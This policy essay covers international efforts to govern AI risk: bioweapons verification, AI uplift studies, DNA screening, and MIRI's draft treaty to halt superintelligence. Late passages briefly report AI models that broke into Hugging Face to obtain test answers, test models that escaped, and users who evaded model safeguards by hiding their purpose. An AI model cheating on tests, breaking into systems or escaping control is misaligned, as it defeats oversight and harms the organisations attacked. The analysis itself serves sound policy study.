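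Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The 2001 draft would have made them declare their most sensitive laboratories and vaccine plants, accept occasional visits to those sites, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Meeting both objections was hard because a visit strict enough to catch a cheat would also reveal more secrets. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

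The first American objection has a scientific basis. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. Some experts, Fluegel reports, increasingly think true verification may be impossible. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. Biological weapons are also easier to hide than a chemical arsenal, which takes tonnes of material, because a laboratory can destroy its bacteria before a visit and grow more afterwards.

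Still, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people in plants far larger than any civilian purpose required, so visitors would have had plenty to notice. The 2001 protocol would probably have worked best against big state programmes like that one. It would have done little about a small laboratory, where help from an AI model would make the most difference.

### The working group in 2026

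In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda for the first time in 21 years. The group was due to finish in December 2025 but did not, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench.

The talks went better in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of the passage on what future verification talks might cover. Transfers of technology remained in dispute. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes,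 while others want to keep their right to refuse. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit.)

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report would go to a review conference in 2027. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not produce inspectors, because the draft that The Trench describes would create another working group to develop verification measures and consider whether to make them binding.

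### When the attacker is not a state

Treaties bind governments, but a person or small group can carry out a biological or chemical attack without any government's help. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Neither government ordered the attack in its country, and inspectors checking national declarations probably would not have prevented either one.

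Both conventions require their members to outlaw such acts at home, but for decades many did little to comply. In April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It binds every UN member, including those that never joined the conventions.

Under the resolution, Kenya, for example, must not help private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must criminalize making, acquiring or using such weapons, or financing anyone who does. It must also track and secure dangerous materials and police its borders and exports. Kenya writes these laws itself, and its police and courts enforce them.

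A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with those that offer it. It has no inspectors and imposes no penalties. Almost every UN member has submitted at least one report, but a government can report that it has a law without enforcing it. In 2016 the Council called for more attention to enforcement, financing, the security of materials, and export controls, which make up most of what the resolution requires beyond passing a criminal law. Countries likewise copied the recommended laws against money laundering faster than they applied them.

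Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI systems. It requires states to control "technology" that is on their national control lists and could help someone design or produce biological or chemical weapons. If South Korea put the weights of a dangerous model on its list, the resolution would require it to secure them. The Security Council could go further and require every state to regulate such models. This would take nine votes out of fifteen and no veto, and could happen much faster than 190 governments could negotiate a treaty. But some governments resented the Council for legislating for them in 2004, and the United States and China, which both have vetoes, would have to accept rules for their own developers.

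### How much models help an attacker

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack failed. A novice would face the same practical problems with less skill. If AI models can make up for the missing skill, many more people could become capable of such attacks.

AI models already do well on written tests of biological knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether such knowledge helps people who have never done laboratory work.

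A 2026 randomised trial gave 153 novices a series of virology tasks in a laboratory. Of the 77 who could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Because so few succeeded, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80 per cent of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of those without. That was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

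The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much stronger models have since replaced them. It is more informative than tests done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks, which cannot show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

Real misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* explains that Anthropic judged their intent from clues such as the pathogen, the country and the institution's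 standing. In one case the company's filters let the model answer because the work focused on weakening a pathogen, which vaccine developers also do.

These users seem to have been doing research already, so the cases are better evidence about skilled people than about novices. They also do not prove that anyone was making a weapon. A researcher in a blocked country might hide their location just to get access to a useful product.

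Lewis doubts that AI changes much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. He writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this overlooks the anthrax letters and Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. His argument is stronger for governments, which have populations to protect, than for a terrorist willing to die. The evidence so far does not show that a model can turn an amateur into a successful attacker. Testing each new model is still justified, because a company can release a better model before a trial of the current one is finished and published.

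### Trump's proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that ...". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged members to treat the speech as a political opening, even though nobody expected AI to solve the verification problem alone.

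The Trench found that neither the White House nor the State Department had published any document explaining the idea, and the United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question to be covered. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

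An AI system could help choose which sites to inspect by comparing a country's scientific papers, equipment purchases and annual reports. It might, for example, identify a supposed vaccine plant that has never sold a vaccine. But illegal laboratories are rare, so even an accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it monitors 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are making weapons, and flags nine of the ten along with 5 per cent of the others, or about 500. Inspectors visiting the flagged laboratories would find a weapons laboratory in roughly one of every 57 visits, compared with one in 1,000 if they chose at random. However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to make these visits.

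### Duties to test models and screen DNA orders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific proposals to the Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises, common testing standards, and a system for reporting serious incidents. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that misuse and loss of control are serious enough to concern the Council, not only economic or technology ministries.

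In June 2026, Amodei called for firmer domestic rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He argued that third parties should have to test models for risks including biological weapons, and that governments should be able to stop the release of those that fail.

An international duty to test could follow the pattern of Resolution 1540. Each state would require its developers to have models tested before release, and its own regulator would enforce the rule. States would have to agree on how much help from a model is too much, which is not yet scientifically settled. They would also need to keep some test questions secret, because a detailed list of what a dangerous model can do might help an attacker. Institutes could compare scores and methods while sharing the most sensitive questions with only a few cleared experts.

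Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, would restrict access instead. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he says that only trusted researchers should have models capable of such advanced biology, and that companies should deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. Checking individual researchers seems sensible, but excluding whole countries would be harder to reconcile with the biological convention, which promises members the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It would also worsen the dispute over transfers that is already holding up the working group.

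Another safeguard is to screen orders for custom DNA, which many biologists buy from specialist companies. The company checks whether a sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This works even if the customer has used an AI model with no safeguards. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily. An international duty to screen would help because screening costs money and a refused customer can try another supplier, so one country with no rules can undermine the efforts of all the others.

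Neither model safeguards nor DNA screening will stop every attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) places both in a wider American plan that also covers detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers and preparing the response. Better vaccines and faster detection would limit the harm from an attack whether or not the attacker had used AI.

### Open-weight models

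Open-weight models weaken any duty on developers, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. Gomes points out that the EU's rules suit this problem poorly. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, but removing the safeguards takes very little computing.

Developers in nearly every country capable of training such a model would therefore have to test it before release. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data would help, because users would find it harder to restore that knowledge than to restore a model's willingness to answer. However, it would not remove abilities that come from the model's general skill in science.

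Gomes opposes broad restrictions, arguing that they push users towards unmonitored models and foreign providers, and deprive poorer countries of one of their few routes to advanced AI. This is a good argument against restricting open-weight models in general, but it is less persuasive for the few that might fail a serious test for biological misuse. A hospital in Ghana could use a slightly older model instead, and nobody could recall a dangerous model once its weights were released.

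Amodei also denies wanting to ban open weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*, he wants mandatory tests for all powerful models, whatever their origin or licence. Critics accuse Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of trying to protect its business from cheaper competitors. The company does have that interest, and an identical test would affect its rivals more. The developer of a closed model that fails can add filters and monitor users, but the developer of an open-weight model may have no adequate fix except keeping the weights private. Although this difference follows from the technology, it is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to design the test.

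Rules for closed models would still be worth having if open-weight models reached the same abilities later. Governments could use a gap of one year to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory and improve their defences.

### Whether a narrow ban would add anything

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, read literally, would forbid almost nothing new. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing them, and covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". A government that uses AI to design a virus as a weapon breaks the convention just as it would without AI. Resolution 1540 already requires states to punish individuals who do the same.

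The existing rules place no explicit duty on the company that makes the model. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that the convention's text can condemn malicious products but does not address the earlier activities that make them possible. A developer has not made a weapon if it sells a model without testing it or lets thieves copy the weights. A new agreement could require states to make developers test for biological misuse, protect the weights of models that fail, and report serious attempts at misuse to a national authority within days. Anthropic shares what it finds with authorities where it thinks this appropriate, but under such an agreement it and its competitors would have to report serious attempts.

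Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could establish these duties without a new ban. At the 2027 review conference, they could agree that their existing promise to prevent the development of biological weapons at home includes supervising AI developers. This would be quicker than a new treaty, though perhaps less binding, and it would require consensus, which members have struggled to reach on much else. A UN Security Council resolution would bind all states, but any permanent member could veto it.

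Lewis thinks calls for an agreement are disconnected from reality. He argues that arms control worked in the Cold War because both sides feared the same catastrophe, whereas China seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without a pause and might use negotiations to slow the United States. He would also keep the talks away from the UN, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. These objections are weakest against a bare ban, which would require China and the United States to give up nothing, and much stronger against the more useful rules that would let outsiders examine a developer's models.

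The US objection came from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Duties that each state enforces through its own regulator would not need such a structure, so they are more likely to be adopted than an inspectorate. But other countries would then have to trust American and Chinese regulators on the basis of published test results and incident reports alone.

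A ban alone might still be useful as a first joint commitment by the United States and China, with duties on developers added later. But the history of the Biological Weapons Convention is a reason to include at least testing and reporting from the start. Its members agreed to a ban in 1972 and left verification for later, and they are still negotiating over it.

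## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a draft under which countries would stop making general-purpose AI more capable, perhaps for decades. The treaty would also restrict AI research, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but leaves the science behind them legal.

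*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* responds mainly to the risk that humans lose control of AI. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably give a system a chosen goal or predict how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence made this way could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task.

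The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the same institute's case for the danger at length. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the book gives far less argument for its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that countries must adopt one now. Both claims depend on whether such a treaty could work.

### The coalition

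An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would set policy and approve inspections. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and decide which research is too dangerous. The council would act only when all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could act alone to change a limit for up to 30 days.

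Other countries could join without voting rights. In return, they could buy AI chips and run large data centres under supervision, which the coalition would not allow outsiders to do. Taiwan, whose chip factories the coalition would need to monitor, could separately promise to follow the rules, as it already does for nuclear inspections.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book and looked more like a UN agency. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decided most matters by majority. The two-member council could act faster and reflects who builds frontier AI, but it lets either government block any lasting change. If the United States and China disagree about loosening a limit, the halt continues, which suits the treaty's purpose. However, a single veto would also stop the regular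 tightening that the limits need.

### Sixteen chips and 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The draft sets its rules by the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
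| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to get a licence at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The treaty proposed here would halt development at that threshold. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above this threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using these models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect.

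To make the limits enforceable, the draft bans clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training uses half of that capacity, the cluster performs 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and reaches:

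- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks;
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 125 million seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chips run about twice as fast.

On either set of figures, a small unmonitored cluster is too slow to be much use for a banned run but fast enough for one that needs approval. Someone with 16 chips could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about five months without any inspector knowing the chips existed. The chip rule therefore does much more to enforce the ban than to support monitoring of runs below the ban's threshold.

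The rule also does little against a government that hides a larger site. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over two days. In a year it could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly eight times the estimate for GPT-4. The draft gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but according to its appendix, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take up to two years.

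Better algorithms weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years 16 chips could do in about five months what takes them four years now. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to cut the chip limit from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.6 of a chip after three. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after three years the limit would cover anyone with two to six home computers. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

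### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP two years before MIRI did. Countries would also regulate systems above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which one H100 running at half capacity can reach in about 23 days. Miotti expected better algorithms to make smaller runs dangerous, so members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits.

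The 2023 draft is stricter about existing models. It requires countries to ban the possession and use of any system above the cap, which would have outlawed GPT-4 as soon as the treaty took effect and required people to delete their copies of the larger open-weight models. MIRI's researchers restrict only further training, because they considered it infeasible to stop people using weights that developers had already released.

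Miotti left most of the enforcement for later. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection agency, but nothing in the draft would keep the ban working if those talks failed. The Biological Weapons Convention has had this problem since 1972. Members would also rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and set up a hotline for leaders to warn each other. Given how slow the warning about the Medicare breach was, these look like the most useful parts of the text, and governments could adopt them without agreeing on a cap.

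### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research to slow progress in AI algorithms. The restrictions would cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to make those chips. The technical body would class some of this research as controlled, which governments would monitor, and the rest as prohibited, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

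The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

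*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines 28 ways to support such a ban. For detecting secret projects, it emphasizes spies and whistleblowers most. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

Known AI companies would face closer checks. Software could scan their code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only to suspected breaches, so that foreigners see fewer trade secrets. Full-time inspectors could also work inside a company, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power stations since 1978. Before a large training run on monitored chips, reviewers would check that the code contains no new methods. This would prevent a secret laboratory that invented a better algorithm from using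 it in a large monitored data centre.

Small experiments are much harder to catch. Barnett (2025), which the paper cites, studied the innovations behind two leading models and found that about half of them had required fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty lets anyone own without monitoring. A secret laboratory of this size would still have trouble knowing which ideas to pursue, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

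The ban would probably achieve more by discouraging people than by catching them. The paper estimates, speculatively, that criminal penalties and lost funding would cut frontier research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take 10 to 100 years instead of one, so the training limits would stay effective for much longer.

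This estimate covers only human researchers, however. According to the paper, AI systems are likely to do a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. AI systems in a hidden data centre could then replace the specialists inspectors had planned to watch, and a project run by a handful of people would have few potential whistleblowers.

### From diplomacy to disruption

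If one member suspects another of cheating, it first asks for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The council can then order an inspection, require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. If it orders an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours.

Since the council needs unanimity, the United States or China could block any of these measures against itself. The draft borrows its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The draft forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites, though satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. If either country cheated, the main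 penalty would be that the other resumes its own programme.

The coalition could go much further against everyone else, including countries that had never joined. Any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that a country or company was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publicly explain what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

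The legal argument for such attacks is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and two governments cannot give up the rights of a third. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the resolution even if the United States and China agreed.

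Scher and colleagues reply that countries will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty permits, so it is better to set out the conditions in advance. This is a fair argument for having rules, but it does not show that attacks would work. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, while conceding that precedents show only that a measure is possible. Those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. Model weights are easier to move than uranium, and a government expecting an attack could copy them to another site first. A threat to bomb data centres might deter a small country that has only one, but using it against the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

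### A staged route

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once, so its researchers sketch a path in stages. First, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including AI-driven first-strike cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. Each country would also begin tracking its own chips. Next, the two would set up secure channels between senior officials, describe their most consequential systems to each other once a year, and give notice of very large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would follow, and its members would use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

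The first two stages would be worthwhile even without the third, because notice of a rival's training run or a warning about an escaped agent is useful to any government. But the gradual approach conflicts with the urgency of the proposal, which cites the nine years of on-and-off negotiations before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If AI negotiations took as long and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would by the end achieve as much as one nearly 20,000 times larger does now. The negotiators would have to set the limits last, and much lower than in the draft.

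### How a halt would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once safety researchers have a multi-year record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong protections against misuse exist. They also suggest that countries might build superintelligence in a jointly monitored project, but they leave the details open. Any change to the treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China.

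Scher and colleagues doubt that the pause could be shortened by having AI systems do the safety research. The first systems able to help might not be able to solve the problem, and people might not be able to trust their answers. The intrusion at Hugging Face supports the second concern, because models that break into another company to get the answers to a test are poor candidates for checking their own safety. The intrusion does not rule out using models for narrower tasks whose results people can verify.

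Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier treaties end and found that none listed achievements that would end the treaty for every member. Most of their exit clauses cover members that want to leave early. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training by four tests: whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether members can tell when they have met it, how much freedom it leaves each country, and whether it has worked before. A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but AI may be no safer when that date arrives. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best but is harder to measure. A run of years without serious accidents is easy to observe, but it would show little about the more powerful systems that the treaty had prevented.

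Finke recommends starting the limits before the conditions are decided. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This notice period is meant to let members respond if an outsider starts building one.

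Finke describes START as perhaps the closest precedent. The table compares the exit terms of both proposals with those of START and three other arms treaties.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
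| START, 1991 | 15 years, then 5-year extensions | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Proposal |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | Proposal |

START shows that rivals can accept strict limits and intrusive checks. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years, and each side shared the data its missiles transmitted during tests. But START let each country keep 6,000 warheads. If one had hidden 50 more, the other could still have destroyed it, so small violations mattered little. In contrast, one successful secret project could defeat the purpose of an AI halt. Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit on computing power less restrictive each year, a problem that START's warhead limit did not have.

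The two AI proposals differ most in what happens when members disagree. Under MIRI's draft the halt continues, so a government that wants to resume must persuade its rival or leave. A country that leaves must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to do. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. This option makes Finke's treaty easier to sign, but it also means the treaty gives much less assurance that AI will be safe when the limits end.

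### Whether the draft has been overtaken

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their treaty would probably be enough if countries adopted it then. They stressed that the halt had to begin before anyone trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research. Once such a system existed, inspectors would need to know what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very far.

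The escape of OpenAI's test models and the British institute's warning about AI-assisted development suggest that this judgment is now out of date. A treaty with the 2025 text would stop large training runs but allow continued use of models that can already do some of the research it prohibits.

Inspectors could screen requests to models in monitored data centres, but not to models on the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which take up about 700 GB. Lowering the chip limit would help, but it would also extend the rules to universities and small firms and make the search for illegal clusters much harder. The warning that delay would make a halt more difficult has proved right, and this now weakens the case for the draft's own thresholds.

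### Lost benefits

A halt would forgo any benefits that more capable AI might bring, such as medical treatments that existing systems cannot find. It would also cost investors a great deal and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, give up the American lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that specialised systems could still improve.

The first part of this reply has become stronger, because the models a freeze would preserve today are far more useful than those of 2025. But they are also more dangerous to leave running, and customers would lose access to them wherever a data centre had to shut down because inspectors could not verify its work. The exemption for specialised systems is also less secure than it looks, because advances in drug discovery or mathematics may come from general-purpose models, and methods that improve those models in these fields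 could also improve them in others.

How much loss people would accept from a halt depends mainly on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would accept a long delay in new medicines to avoid catastrophe, but someone who puts it at one in a million would not, however the treaty was designed.

### Surveillance and secrets

The draft would require governments to track AI researchers, monitor where they work and let foreign officials interview them. A government could use the same powers against dissidents or inconvenient scientists. Scher and colleagues respond that unrestricted development is a greater threat to freedom because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

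That comparison works only if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before any benefit, and there may be none. The proposed safeguards are narrow powers, transparency and international oversight. The first two are sensible, but the oversight would come from a council of two governments, neither of which has much reason to object to how the other treats its own researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* itself warns that governments could use some of its methods for political repression. Protected channels for whistleblowers carry much less of this risk than monitoring software on every researcher's computer.

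Companies would worry about their secrets because the technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, including what it found in the training code of approved runs. The draft has inspectors read this material on site, under supervision, and take away no storage devices. These rules would prevent bulk copying, but inspectors could still remember good ideas they had read. A stolen training method would have limited value during the halt, when nobody could use it in a large run, but it would become very valuable if the halt collapsed.

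### Cheating during a long pause

A country caught cheating could still win if its rival responded too slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the rival would have to respond. In the main example, two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower cheats, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to learn as it gets closer.

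However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. After two years, catching up would take only 5.7 months. Monitoring must then detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In the example, adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for it once catching up takes less than about 6.9 months, which happens in the nineteenth month. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

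Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario and are not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it counts against long pauses. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a five-year pause, and MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades.

MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the advantage a cheat gains from waiting would stop growing too. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, and relied on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning. Much of that verification still needs years of development, so the treaty should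 require a cap on production from the first day.

### Political will

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty. MIRI argues that political will often seems absent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or public pressure could change minds quickly. The public may already support a halt more than its leaders do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

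The events of 2026 have so far weighed against MIRI's reply. Two months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, the G20 still settled for voluntary objectives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an NPR report from September that President Trump had played down calls for a slowdown. The year's intrusions did little lasting damage, so a worse one might still increase political support for a treaty. But a treaty written in the weeks after a disaster would probably be simpler than MIRI's fifteen articles, which is a good reason to develop the verification tools beforehand.

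Opponents often argue that a halt would hand the lead to China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but MIRI proposes a joint halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This holds for a government that expects to lose control of what it builds, because it would gain nothing by finishing first. But a government that expects to keep control has every reason to race, and may sign a treaty only to slow its rival. An agreement would therefore require leaders in Washington and Beijing to share the same view of the danger, and each side to believe that the other holds it.

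## Conditional treaties and framework conventions

Governments that will not halt AI development now might still promise to pause it if it becomes too dangerous. Under a conditional treaty, developers could keep training frontier models until testers found an unacceptable risk. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves binding detail to later protocols. It requires even less of states at first, because they can join before anyone has agreed on limits.

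### The conditional AI safety treaty

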